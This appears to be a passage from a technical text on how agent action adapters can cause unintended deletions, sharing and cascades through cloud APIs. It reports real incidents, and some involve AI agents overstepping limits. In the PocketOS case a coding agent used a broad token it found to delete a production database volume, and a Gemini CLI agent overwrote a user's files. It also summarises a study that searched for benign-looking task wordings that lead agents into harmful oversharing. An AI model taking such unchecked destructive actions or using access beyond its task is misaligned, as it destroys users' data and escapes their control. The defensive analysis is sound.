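Atlassian, the company behind the project tracker Jira and the shared workspace Confluence, gives each cloud customer one or more "sites", each containing all the products the customer uses there. In 2021 Atlassian built the functions of a separate app, Insight, into one of its main products. Its engineers then had to remove the old app from the sites that had installed it, and they had an existing script for the job. Atlassian (2022) reviews what happened next in detail.

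The team requesting the deletion gave the team running it the identifiers of the sites where the Insight apps were installed, instead of the identifiers of the apps. The deletion API accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted the app or site each one referred to, without warning which it was about to delete.

Three safeguards might have caught the error, but none did. Peer reviewers confirmed that the script called the right endpoint (the address within an API that performs a given operation) in the right way, but nobody checked what the identifiers referred to. The engineers also tried the script in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but the identifiers did not exist there, so the trial could not reveal that they belonged to sites. Finally, the engineers ran the script in production on a first group of 30 sites. It removed only the Insight app from them, because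 someone had collected the correct identifiers for that group before the misunderstanding.

The second run deleted 883 sites, one after another, between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April 2022. The sites belonged to 775 customers, except for some that were Atlassian's own. The first customer complaint arrived at 07:46, 15 minutes before the deletions ended. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the sites were deleted through a standard workflow. The company started its major-incident process at 08:17 and connected the complaint to the script at 08:53.

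The deletion also removed the sites' web addresses and their administrators' contact details. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most affected customers could not use it to report that their site was missing. Atlassian also did not have a reliable list of whom to call.

Atlassian had backups, but it had never automated the restoration of many sites at once into databases that other customers were still using. Its first method created a new site with new identifiers for each lost one, then replaced the old identifiers wherever other systems had stored them. This took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and restoring every site this way would have taken three weeks. A second method reused the old identifiers, which removed over half of the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours. The first method recovered 112 sites and the second recovered the remaining 771. The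 first customers returned on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Atlassian puts the permanent loss at no more than the five minutes of data before each deletion. The company has since committed to soft deletes, which hide data for a set time before destroying it.

An adapter could make this same error. Suppose an action language has remove_app(p), where p has the type "app", and the adapter passes p to an endpoint that deletes whatever the identifier belongs to. The endpoint receives p as a string without its type, so if the string identifies a site, the endpoint deletes the site. Permission to remove an app never includes permission to remove a site, so a faithful adapter would refuse the call.

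Drive has the same design on a smaller scale. It treats a folder as a kind of file, so files.delete accepts the identifier of either. An adapter that implemented remove_document(d) with this call would delete the entire Flat folder if d identified that folder instead of a document.

### Deleting what depends on the object

Some providers store backups as part of the original data or attach them to its record, so deleting the original can also delete the backups meant to outlast it.

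In April 2026 this happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS kept its production database on Railway, a cloud host, in a "volume", storage that persists when the program using it restarts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post on X, which ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes at length. Crane was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was meant to do routine work in a test environment, but it came across a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume.

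*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, gives the company's account. The agent found a Railway token stored on the user's machine and used it to send a single request, volumeDelete, whose only argument was the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway's API verified the token and deleted the volume immediately, as it would have for any deployment script.

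The token gave access to everything in the account, the widest scope Railway offers. Railway also issues tokens for one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. If the token had covered only the test environment, Railway would probably have rejected the call. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

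Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. But an adapter's author could easily make the same unchecked assumption, because the request does not show which environment a volume serves.

Anyone who knew Railway through its website would also have expected to be able to undo a deletion. When a user deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying it, and the user could cancel during that time. The API had no such delay. Abdelwahab writes that Railway added the 48-hour delay to API deletions in the week of the incident.

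Crane and Railway give different accounts of the backups. Crane writes that the call deleted the database and all its volume-level backups within nine seconds, and that Railway stored those backups on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab writes that the call set off a "cascading delete", which made the backups "look unavailable in the UI", and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has configured any. Yet he also reports that Railway corrected the fault by delaying "the delete on the backups themselves", which is hard to reconcile with backups that only looked unavailable. Either way, Crane couldn't reach the backups at the time to restore the database. Railway later recovered the data, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all of it back, but he doesn't say which copy it came from.

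They also assign blame differently. Crane faults both the agent and the API, which didn't ask for confirmation. Abdelwahab emphasizes the agent's role, since it bypassed the protections in Railway's other tools by directly calling what he calls a legacy endpoint.

Railway's staff already knew that the dashboard and the API handled deletion differently. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer's post on Railway's support forum, describes a deletion on 13 April. Two volumes attached at the same location had stopped a database from starting, so the customer called volumeDelete on one of them, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the call deletes immediately and permanently, that this was in the API documentation, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The reply must predate the change that followed the PocketOS case, because it describes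 the old behaviour as current.

No agent is mentioned in that thread, and the outcome was worse. The customer, antjanlaban, asked for any copy, even a raw one, but the employee offered no recovery and did not mention disaster backups. An adapter's author therefore shouldn't count a provider's private copies as a way to undo an action. The author should promise that data "can be restored" only if the user can restore it or the provider has committed to restoring it for everyone.

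### What an adapter can find out before it deletes

An adapter can read the call and can usually look up part of the provider's state. The provider's rules are mostly in the documentation, if they are recorded at all.

| Mechanism | Visible in the request | Only in the provider's state | Only in documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Whether the call names a member or the whole container, if the API has separate forms for them | What the container holds, and who owns it | Whether the contents go too |
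| Link | Nothing | Whether an entry is a link, and where it leads | Whether the delete routine follows it |
| Identifier | The type of object, if the identifier or the endpoint shows it | What the identifier belongs to | Which types the endpoint accepts |
| Dependents | Nothing | Which backups exist | Whether they survive, and for how long anyone can undo the deletion |

The request provides the least information. Checking it would have caught the registry mistake, because the command to delete a key has a different form from the command to delete a value. Checking can also catch a wrong identifier if the provider includes the type in it, as Amazon's cloud does with "vol-" for volumes and "snap-" for snapshots. The endpoint Atlassian's engineers used gave no such indication of type, and neither does files.delete.

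An adapter can close many of these gaps by looking up the object before deleting it. It can check whether d is a folder in Drive before calling files.delete, and whether each entry in a Windows directory is a junction before emptying the directory. Atlassian's script could have checked what each identifier belonged to. The results of these checks can be out of date by the time the deletion runs.

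PocketOS could not have learned from a lookup that deleting the volume would also delete its backups. An adapter could have listed the backups and found them all present, but it would have found the same on a provider that keeps backups after a deletion. The adapter's author has to learn in advance which rule the provider follows.

Documentation can be accurate and still mislead. Railway's page on volumes described the 48-hour window, while its API reference described volumeDelete as permanent. An author who had read only the first page, or had successfully undone a deletion in the dashboard, could in good faith have promised 48 hours to restore a volume. The sentence that the support employee quoted from the API reference covers "the volume and all its data", but it is unclear whether that includes the backups. The only way to find out is to create a test volume, back it up, delete it through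 the API call the adapter will use, and check whether the backup still exists.

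## Bulk operations, default values and whole-list replacement

A folder's contents and a volume's backups are at least related to the object a call deletes. A call can also change unrelated objects when a pattern matches more than intended, the provider fills in a missing parameter, or the adapter replaces a whole list to change one entry. None of the incidents below involved an action language either.

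### Patterns and filters

A selector is the part of a call that describes the objects to act on instead of naming them. It may be a wildcard such as logs-*, which matches every name beginning with "logs-", or a query such as "all drafts older than a year". *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) warns that an agent might read "clean up old records" as permission to call delete_records with a wildcard. An action language can prevent this by accepting only the identifier of a single document. But if the adapter checks only that the argument is text, remove_document("*") could reach a provider that treats the asterisk as matching everything.

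Elastic's search engine, Elasticsearch, stores documents in collections called indices. Its "delete by query" call deletes every document that matches a query. According to the call's reference page, *Delete documents*, the index name may contain wildcards, and a request that omits the name applies to every index.

The set of documents that match a query can grow after the user approves a deletion. Suppose the agent finds 12 old drafts and the user agrees to delete them, but a colleague imports 300 more old drafts before the adapter sends the delete query. Elasticsearch fixes the set of documents when it begins processing the request, so it deletes all 312. If the action was defined as deleting only the 12 drafts the user approved, the other 300 deletions are a semantic gap.

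An empty filter is riskier still, because many services treat it as no filter. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how this took customers offline at Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for others. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet. Its engineers wrote a cleanup task to remove prefixes that customers no longer wanted on Cloudflare. The task requested a list of prefixes with the filter "pending_delete", but gave the filter no value. The server ignored the filter when its value was empty, so it returned every customer prefix, and the task treated them all as ready for deletion.

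The task ran for 50 minutes and withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes before an engineer stopped it. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but not a task that made changes without a customer's request. The test data also differed too much from the real data to reveal the mistake.

The faulty request only read data, and the task then deleted prefixes from the list it returned. A checker that examined each call separately would have classified the read as harmless and each deletion as ordinary. An adapter can guard against this by checking that every returned record meets the requested condition, in this case that each prefix was marked for deletion.

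### Parameters that the caller leaves out

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost a large part of its computer systems in May 2024. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google operators left one parameter blank in early 2023 when they used an internal tool to set up the fund's private cloud, a group of servers reserved for one customer. The system filled in a default that nobody knew about, a fixed one-year term with automatic deletion at the end.

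When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud. Google Cloud warns customers before deletions they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one and received no warning. Staff at both companies worked around the clock for several days to restore the private cloud, helped by backups in a separate Google storage service. CyberInsider's *Google Cloud shares details on incident impacting 620000 people* reports that the fund's members could not access their accounts for over a week.

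Any test of the setup tool would have shown a working private cloud, since the deletion was still a year away. The definition of an action that creates something therefore has to include how long that thing will last. The adapter's author also has to learn what the provider does with each parameter the adapter omits. Setting a parameter explicitly is safer even when the default is suitable, because the provider may change the default later.

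Defaults can differ between services from the same provider. Many Google services accept a field mask, a list of the fields that an update should change. According to Google Cloud's *google.cloud.dataplex v1.types.UpdateEncryptionConfigRequest*, a reference page for its data-management service Dataplex, an update without a mask changes only the fields that the caller has given a value. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.apigateway v1.types.UpdateApiRequest* specifies that, for the API Gateway service, an update without a mask overwrites all fields. An adapter written for the first rule could erase a description under the second by leaving it out of the update.

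### Adding one member and removing two

Suppose an action add_member(group, person) is meant to add the person to the group and change nothing else. The provider has one call that lists a group's members in pages and another that replaces the whole member list. The group has 12 members, the last two being Ines and Tom, and the user wants to add Maya.

1. The adapter asks for the members. The provider returns the first ten and a token for fetching the next page.
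2. The adapter ignores the token and adds Maya to the ten names.
3. It sends the resulting 11 names as the new member list.
4. The provider replaces the old list and reports success.

The promised and real effects are

P(a, s) = {add Maya}
E(a, s) = {add Maya, remove Ines, remove Tom},

so the gap is {remove Ines, remove Tom}. The adapter has done everything the action requires. If it checks afterwards that Maya is in the group, the check passes, and so does a comparison between the list it sent and the list the provider now holds. A test on a group of ten or fewer people would also pass. The group has shrunk from 12 members to 11, but the adapter never knew that there were 12.

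The adapter could make the same change in several other ways.

| Method | Members afterwards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the list, with a field mask | 11 | Ines and Tom are still removed |
| Send a patch that contains the list | 11 | Ines and Tom are still removed |
| Read every page, then replace the list | 13 | The write undoes changes made since the read |
| Send a patch that appends one entry | 13 | Maya may appear twice if she was already a member |
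| Use a dedicated "add member" call | 13 | Membership may have effects outside the list |

A field mask that names only the member list protects the group's other fields, such as its description. It doesn't protect Ines and Tom, because a mask covers either the whole list or none of it. *Field masks*, part of Google's guidance for API designers, requires services to reject a mask that picks out one entry by its position. A provider could instead store the members as a map keyed by each person's identifier, and let a mask name one key. Google lists this as a non-standard extension, so an adapter can't assume a provider supports it.

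Google's services also accept the mask "*", which replaces the whole object. Google cautions API designers about its effect on fields they add later. If the provider adds a setting for who may post to the group, an older adapter that sends "*" will leave the setting blank and could reset it.

Patch calls are meant for partial changes, but the format determines how small a change can be. JSON Merge Patch, a common format, can leave the description alone, but it replaces the whole of any list included in the patch. JSON Patch can append a single entry, so the adapter doesn't need to read the list. But it is less reliable for a remove_member action, because it identifies list entries by position. If someone else leaves the group before the patch is applied, position 7 may belong to a different person.

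Reading every page fixes the original mistake, provided the adapter recognises the last one. Requesting a larger page isn't enough because, under Google's guidance, a service may cap the page size and may return fewer results than requested, or none, before the end of a collection. For one of its APIs, Google specifies that only an empty nextPageToken marks the end of the collection. Once the adapter has read all 12 names, it writes back 13. But if a colleague removes Ines between the read and the write, the write puts her back, unless a version check makes the provider reject it.

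Google's *Repeated fields* allows reading and rewriting a short list, of fewer than about ten entries, when simultaneous changes aren't a concern or a version check guards against them. If an API needs to change one entry in one indivisible step, the guidance calls for separate "add" and "remove" calls. The "add" call must return an error if the entry is already present, which also prevents duplicates. However, some providers will deliberately omit these calls because the guidance forbids them for resources designed for "declarative" tools, which describe the whole desired state and let the provider bring it about.

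The dedicated call fits add_member best of the methods in the table because its only inputs are the group and the person. It still doesn't specify what the provider does when someone joins, such as giving Maya access to every document shared with the group.

### Operations that stop halfway

A bulk call can fail after it has changed some of its targets. For example, Elasticsearch's "delete by query" deletes documents in batches. If a document has changed since the operation began, its deletion fails, and by default the whole operation stops. According to Elastic, deletions that have already succeeded remain in effect.

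Suppose an action must delete 100 documents and the call stops after 40. There is no gap, but the adapter is unfaithful because 60 required deletions are missing. If the adapter reports to the agent only that the call failed, the user may believe that nothing has changed. The provider's response gives the number of deleted documents and details of any failures, but doesn't list the deleted documents. An adapter that needs to report them therefore has to record the identifiers beforehand and look up each one afterwards.

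Partial changes also complicate recovery. In the Cloudflare outage, the cleanup task withdrew some prefixes and removed the settings that connected others to Cloudflare's products. Tuber and Trumic report that many customers could restore their prefixes from the dashboard, but about 300 prefixes needed manual work by engineers. The last came back more than four hours after the task stopped.

A sequence of separate calls can do even more damage if it continues after a failure. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* summarises a July 2025 case reported by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager experimenting with Google's command-line coding agent. Gupta had asked the agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent began moving the files as if it had worked.

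On Windows, the result of a move depends on whether the destination exists. Moving a.txt to "archive" puts the file inside the folder of that name if there is one, and otherwise renames the file to "archive". Moving b.txt to "archive" then gives it the same name and can overwrite the first file. By Gupta's account, the moves overwrote all but one of the files. A post on the forum for the coding agent Cursor, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes a similar loss from a renaming script that used one command shell's syntax in another.

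The evidence for both losses is the users' own reports, although someone replying on Cursor's forum accepted that an overwrite destroyed the 883 files. The remedy in both cases is a simple check before moving or renaming anything. An adapter can work out each file's destination and refuse if two files share one or if something is already there.

### A provider that requires exact names

Some providers have narrowed their API calls. Before Elasticsearch 8.0, a user could delete all indices matching a wildcard. Elastic's *Migrating to 8.0* explains that the setting action.destructive_requires_name is now on by default, to prevent people from deleting indices that happen to match a pattern. A request to delete logs-* fails, and the caller has to name each index. The setting also applies to closing an index and to changing the blocks that restrict its use.

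For an adapter, the main benefit is that the request no longer depends on which indices exist when it arrives. If the user approves deleting logs-may and someone then creates logs-june, the call still deletes only logs-may.

The setting covers fewer operations than its name suggests. "Delete by query" still accepts wildcards, so one request can remove every document and leave the indices in place but empty. Wildcards also work when deleting data streams, which group several indices under one name. According to Elastic's *Delete data streams*, deleting a stream also deletes its indices. An administrator can turn the setting off. Even when it is on, a single call can include a comma-separated list of names, according to Elastic's *Delete indices*. An adapter could look up every index that matches logs-* and send the full list, which the setting permits even though it deletes the same indices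 as the wildcard would.

The Cloudflare task would also have satisfied such a rule, because it already had the name of every prefix it was about to delete.

### Limits on the number of changes

A numerical cap seems to cover all of these cases. In *What does max_docs do in context of _delete_by_query*, a question on Elastic's forum, a developer wants to use the max_docs parameter as a hard limit so that nobody can accidentally delete all the data. Caps reduce the damage from an overly broad selector. If Cloudflare's cleanup task could have removed only 20 prefixes per run, an engineer might have noticed the problem long before the task had removed 1,100.

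But max_docs also has a broad default, which is no limit. When it is set, a call that matches too many documents stops at the limit instead of failing. If a query matches 5,000 documents and max_docs is 10, the call deletes ten, and the caller can't control which ten unless the request specifies an order. Elastic gives an example that deletes a document by its user ID with max_docs set to 1, which is safe only if the user has exactly one document. An adapter should count the matches first and delete nothing if there are too many.

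What a limit counts also matters. The faulty add_member adapter updates one group with one write, so a limit of one group per action would permit it. A rule that add_member may never remove anyone would forbid the result, but that rule limits the kind of change rather than the number of changes.

Even when the count is correct, a cap on the number of objects doesn't account for how important each object is. UniSuper lost one private cloud, which even a cap of one would have allowed. Laravel (2026) reports that the Cloudflare outage made all of Laravel Cloud, its service for hosting other companies' applications, unreachable, although the applications and databases were still running. A cap of 20 prefixes would have spared many Cloudflare customers, but Laravel's prefixes could still have been among the first 20.

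Amazon chose a different kind of limit after an outage of S3, its cloud storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer investigating a slow billing system on 28 February 2017 ran a command to remove a few servers. One mistyped input made the command remove a larger set, including servers that supported two other parts of S3. One part recorded the location of every stored object in the region, and the other allocated space for new objects. Both parts needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for years, and S3 did not return to normal for more than four hours.

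Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave a part of the system below its minimum required capacity. The slower pace gives people time to react. The minimum protects the system better than a fixed cap on removals would, because removing five servers may be harmless when there are hundreds but disastrous when there are six. An adapter could likewise refuse to remove a group's last owner, which a cap of one removal would allow.

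A minimum count works well for servers because they are largely interchangeable. UniSuper had other private clouds, so a rule requiring it to keep at least one would not have prevented the deletion. To prevent it, someone who knew what ran on that private cloud would have had to mark it as protected.

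## Sharing and notification that the action does not mention

Moving a private document into a shared folder can give hundreds of people access to it, yet the move would pass almost any cap on the number of changes because it changes only one object. Other ordinary actions email people or send information to an outside website, with no indication of this in their names.

### Counting the new readers

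Let V(d, s) be the set of people whom the provider would allow to open document d in state s. The sharing effect of an action a on d is the set of readers after the call minus the set before it:

share(a, s) = V(d, s′) ∖ V(d, s),

where s′ is the state after the call. If the action's promise doesn't allow all of these new readers, there is a semantic gap. A refinement proof misses it if the simplified state leaves out readers, so the adapter's author has to track V explicitly.

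Suppose file_into(document, folder) is defined to put a document in a folder and change nothing else. The user asks the agent to file a private draft of the salary review under "Planning". Three people and a separate group of 140 can open that folder. When the adapter moves the draft, the draft inherits the folder's permissions, so up to 143 more people can open it. The exact number depends on who is in the group and who already had access.

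| Situation | New readers |
|---|---|
| Nobody overlaps, and nobody had access before | 143 |
| One of the three people also belongs to the group | 142 |
| Twenty members of the group could already open the draft | 123 |
| One of the group's 140 members is itself a group of 60 other people | 202 |

An adapter that counted new entries in the draft's permission list would find four in every case, one for each of the three people and one for the group.

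Moving a file can also remove someone's access. In an example from Google's *Moving content from Drive shared folders*, users A and B have access to a file wherever it is, while C has access only through folder X. After the file moves to folder Y, A, B and D can open it but C can't. The sharing effect is {D}, and C also loses access, which file_into doesn't specify. Someone who moves a file from a shared folder to their own Drive sees a warning and then gets a chance to undo the move, but an adapter's call doesn't go through that screen.

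### Drive's inheritance rule

In Google Drive, a folder's permissions pass down to everything inside it whenever the permissions or the folder structure change. Under an older version of Google's sharing guide, an app could delete an inherited permission from a file in a user's own Drive. An adapter could therefore move the salary draft and then delete the four permissions the draft had inherited. Google (2025) announced that a stricter rule would apply to every app from February 2026. Under this rule, described in Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*, anyone with access to a folder has at least the same access to everything in it, and an attempt to delete an inherited permission returns an error. The same adapter, unchanged, would now move the draft, fail to delete the permissions and leave the draft open to everyone with access to the folder.

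The exception is a folder with "limited access", which only its owner and the people added to it directly can open. Individual files can't have this setting. Google's *Migration update on restricted access items* (2026) announced the automatic conversion of older exceptions to limited access, without changing who could see the files.

The draft can also gain readers after the move. An owner can stop a document's editors from sharing it, but once the owner puts the document in a shared folder, any change to the folder's access also applies to the document, according to Google's *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025). Previously, this happened only if the document's owner made the change. A colleague who shares "Planning" with a contractor now also shares the salary draft, perhaps without knowing it is there.

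Shared drives, whose files belong to the drive instead of a person, work similarly. Brown University's *Guide to Transferring Files into a Google Shared Drive* explains that when someone moves a file in, every existing member of the drive gains access to it, and people who had direct access to the file keep that access.

Links can widen access even further. Suppose get_link(document) is described as only returning a document's address. To make the address work for whoever receives it, the adapter might add a Drive permission of type "anyone", which makes V everybody on the internet. According to Google, a separate field, allowFileDiscovery, determines whether people can also find the document through search. Turning it off makes strangers less likely to come across the document but doesn't change V.

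### Calendar guests, mentions and link previews

Suppose add_event(title, time, guests) is described as recording a meeting and who is due to attend. According to Google's *Create events*, the event appears on the main calendar of every guest. The sendUpdates parameter controls the emails, and Google's *Events*, the reference page for the call, lists three values for it: "all" notifies every guest, "externalOnly" notifies guests who don't use Google Calendar, and "none" notifies nobody. Setting it to "none" therefore stops the emails, but the event still appears on guests' calendars.

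By default, guests can also see who else is coming and invite more people. Google's guide describes a recruiting app that creates separate events for a candidate and an interviewer to protect the interviewer's identity. An adapter that put both on one event with the default settings would reveal the interviewer's identity to the candidate. Google's *Calendar API . events* also lists sendUpdates as a parameter of the call that deletes an event, so removing a meeting from one person's calendar can email everyone invited.

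The workplace chat service Slack parses some syntax in messages specially, and apps use this syntax to mention people, as Slack's *Formatting text for app surfaces* explains. If an agent quotes a document that contains this syntax, an adapter that sends the text unchanged can notify someone the user never meant to contact.

Slack also "unfurls" links by default, adding previews to them. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, Slack visits the address to build the preview and, if an app is associated with the link, sends that app an event. The website therefore receives a request as soon as the adapter posts the message, before anyone clicks. If the address contains a customer's name or a secret token, the website's operator receives that too. The request may also change something on the site, as when Google's Web Accelerator followed the "delete" links in Backpack. V doesn't register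 any of this because no document has gained a reader, so the adapter's author has to track it separately.

### Readers the adapter cannot list

To compute V, an adapter has to replace each group with its members. A group can contain other groups, whose members Google (2020) calls "indirect members" of the outer group. Google has a call that finds both direct and indirect members, but it works only for customers with certain paid editions and returns an error for everyone else. The caller must also have permission to view every membership involved.

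A group's settings can restrict its member list to members or managers, according to Google. In a post on an administrators' forum, *Groups/Settings/and Viewing Members*, Fitchie (2025) described running many groups only to control access to shared drives, with settings that prevented people from viewing a group's members in Drive. The user who files the salary draft may therefore see a group's name but not its members. An adapter that uses that user's credential has no more access to the member list than the user does.

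Even a complete list goes out of date. Otis College's *G-Drive* warns staff that access through a group changes when the group's membership does. According to Catholic University's *Managing Access to a Google Shared Drive Using Google Groups*, such a change can take up to 30 minutes to affect access to a shared drive, and the person affected gets no email. Someone added to a group next month could become the draft's 144th reader without any further call from the adapter.

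The formula for share(a, s) leaves that person out because it compares only the states just before and just after the call. Its result is the same whether the adapter shares a document with 140 named people or with a group that currently has 140 members. The promise should distinguish the two by naming the group itself, since an adapter can verify "whoever belongs to Planning" even when it can't see the members. A user who approves that wording should also see the current number of members, if available, because a group's name gives little idea of its size.

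The order of changes also matters. Suppose a manager removes Tom from the group and the adapter then files the draft. If the provider checks Tom's access against old data, he could still open the draft. In *Zanzibar*, Pang, Caceres and colleagues describe the system Google built to prevent this in Drive, Calendar and other services. The system respects the order of permission changes, and a program can require that a check use data at least as recent as a particular change. An adapter's author can't assume that other providers offer the same guarantee.

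### Unread documents and revoked access

Access to the salary draft should count as an effect from the moment the provider grants it to the 143 people, even if none of them has opened the draft. Granting access changes the provider's state and removes a protection the user was relying on. It is also the last point at which a checker can intervene, since the adapter plays no part when a colleague later opens the draft. Reading the draft is a further effect that access makes possible. Most of the 143 people will probably never open it, and there may be no harm if the user notices within a minute. The gap exists however likely somebody is to read the draft, though that likelihood affects how serious it is.

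Revoking access restores the old permissions, but people still know what they read and keep any copies they made. Moving the document to the trash doesn't revoke access in Drive, where, according to Google, everyone with access to a trashed file can still copy, download, export and share it.

Some of the new access can also outlast the revocation. Suppose an editor shares the draft directly with Ola while it is in "Planning". Moving the draft out removes the access that came from the folder, but Ola's permission stays because it belongs to the draft itself. Google also warns that when permission changes to the same file overlap, only the last one applies, so a revocation can be lost. Drive can set an expiry date on a person's or group's access to a file, which limits the exposure but doesn't affect copies.

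An action language should therefore treat new access as irreversible even when the provider has a call to revoke it, just as EffectWorld treats a sent email as irreversible.

### Agents that choose to share too widely

An agent can also expose data by requesting broad access. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for benign instructions that cause desktop agents to do damage. They started with ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents. Language models reworded each task while keeping it realistic and benign, and an agent carried it out. The system then revised the wording until the agent did something harmful, for up to ten rounds.

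With Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025, they analysed 437 successful cases. A language model sorted these by cause and put 41 (9.4%) under overly broad sharing and permissions. In one, the user wanted to edit every file in a folder without access problems. The agent changed the permissions on the whole folder so that any account on the machine could read and modify the files.

The 9.4% is a share of the harms found by searching for them, so it doesn't indicate how often agents overshare in normal use. The category also includes cases in which the agent locked the user out, as well as cases of exposed data. Three researchers reviewed a sample of the harms that the automatic evaluator had flagged in two Claude models and confirmed 79.5% of them.

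These agents chose the broad permissions and applied them directly, with no action language or adapter between them and the computer. With file_into, the agent asks only for a document to go into a folder, and the adapter's call adds readers the agent didn't ask for. The two faults can produce the same exposure, but they differ in what the agent requested. If the agent requests share(document, everyone) and the adapter does exactly that, the remedy is a better agent or a checker that refuses the request. A more careful agent would not prevent the exposure when file_into gives 143 people access, because it would make the same request if it relied on the action's description.

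In another case from the study, a user wanted to email people who had not paid their tuition and asked the agent to include "any supporting finance documents". Claude 4.5 Opus attached the entire payment spreadsheet. The fault was the agent's, because it selected the file. If the agent had selected a one-page extract and an adapter had sent the full spreadsheet, the fault would have been in the adapter.

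### Keeping sharing out of other actions

An adapter can pass sendUpdates as "none", turn off the notification email in Drive's call for adding a permission, suppress Slack's previews, and disable any syntax that would mention someone. But Google cautions that some calendar emails may go out whatever the setting, so the action cannot guarantee that no email is sent. Google's *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum* adds that "none" can stop events from syncing to external calendars, or lose them altogether for some users. An adapter that suppresses notifications may therefore fail to do what the action requires. Suppressing an email about shared access also leaves that access in place, and may hide a mistake from the only person who would have noticed it.

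The safer rule for file_into is to refuse any move that would add readers. The adapter can often check this without listing individual readers. Each entry in a permission list has a holder, which may be a person, a group, a domain or "anyone". If every holder with access to the folder already has at least the same access to the document, the move can't add a reader, regardless of who belongs to the groups. The salary draft fails this test because none of the folder's four holders has access to the draft. The test also rejects some harmless moves, such as when Ines has access to the folder by name but to the document through a group whose members the adapter can't see. The test checks access only at the time of the move, so the language's author still has to decide whether file_into may expose a document to people who gain access to the folder later.

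Sharing can then become a separate action, share(document, holder, role). To file the draft where colleagues can read it, the agent first requests share for each of the four holders. A checker can apply its own rules to those requests or ask the user to confirm them, and file_into will then pass the test. However, these permissions belong to the document, so they remain when someone moves it out of the folder.

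If the draft should stay private, the adapter can leave it where it is and put a shortcut in "Planning". It can also create a subfolder and limit access to it before moving the draft inside. Colleagues will still see the subfolder's name, so the adapter should choose a neutral one. The adapter's account may not be allowed to limit access, but the adapter can check this beforehand in the `canDisableInheritedPermissions` field. In a shared drive, the organisers can open even a limited-access folder, so moving a private draft there adds readers unless the organisers already had access.

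## Writes that set off other writes

When an adapter moves a draft into a Google Drive folder, Drive responds with a second change, giving the folder's readers access to the draft. Such a cascade can run through several steps and affect data not specified in the call. Whether an adapter's author can foresee it depends largely on where the rule that causes it is defined: in a database's design, in the provider's own code, in ownership links between objects, or in settings that customers can edit.

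### Rules in the database's design

In a relational database, a foreign key is a column whose value has to match an existing row, usually in another table. It carries a rule for what happens when someone deletes that row, and the *Constraints* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual describes the options. By default, the deletion usually fails if other rows still refer to that row. With ON DELETE CASCADE, the database deletes the referring rows too. With ON DELETE SET NULL, it keeps them but blanks the reference, so deleting a customer would leave their orders without any record of who placed them.

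Suppose an action delete_customer(c) is meant to delete a customer's record and change nothing else. In the shop's database, every order refers to a customer and every order line refers to an order, and both foreign keys are set to ON DELETE CASCADE. If a customer called Nadia has 4 orders with 11 lines between them, deleting her record also deletes those orders and lines.

1. The adapter sends a command to delete Nadia's row.
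2. The database deletes the 4 orders that refer to her row.
3. It deletes the 11 lines that refer to those orders.
4. It reports that it has deleted one row.

The deletion actually removes 1 + 4 + 11 = 16 rows, and 15 of them are in the semantic gap. The reply does not report those 15 rows. In an example from *Cascade Deletes*, a guide by the PostgreSQL hosting company Supabase, the reply is "DELETE 1" even though the deletion also emptied two other tables.

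The full set of effects can be written as

E(a, s) = E₀ ∪ E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …,

where E₀ contains the changes the call makes itself, and each later set contains the changes that rules make in response to the set before it. For Nadia, the three sets have 1, 4 and 11 members. Now suppose the shop adds a rule that refunds every deleted order and emails the customer about it. The rule responds to the four deletions in E₁, so E₂ gains four refunds and four emails, and the total rises from 16 effects to 24. A backup could bring back the 16 rows, but it would not recover the money or unsend the emails.

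Whether the refunds go out depends on where the shop put the rule. A trigger, which is code that the database runs when a row changes, also runs when a cascade deletes an order. A rule in the shop's application may not run, because these deletions don't pass through the application.

PostgreSQL's manual describes CASCADE as appropriate when the referring row is a component that can't exist on its own, such as an order line. For independent objects, it describes a rule that blocks the deletion as more appropriate, so that an application has to delete each object explicitly. By that standard, deleting a customer should not delete their orders. Adapters have to work with databases whose designers chose otherwise, and one blocking rule may not be enough to protect a row. In Supabase's example, a row's reference without CASCADE blocked a deletion, but once the same row gained another reference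 with CASCADE, the deletion succeeded and the row was deleted too.

Some commands cascade much further than a row-by-row deletion. *Post mortem on Linear incident from Jan 24th, 2024* (Lallo, 2024) describes a mistake by engineers at Linear, which makes project-tracking software. They wanted to clear a new table that no customer was using yet, so they ran TRUNCATE, which empties a table, with the CASCADE option. The command also emptied every table that had a foreign key to the new one, including rows that didn't point to it. The engineers had expected it to remove only the new table's rows and any test rows that pointed to them. Customers lost comments, notifications, and the descriptions of issues and documents.

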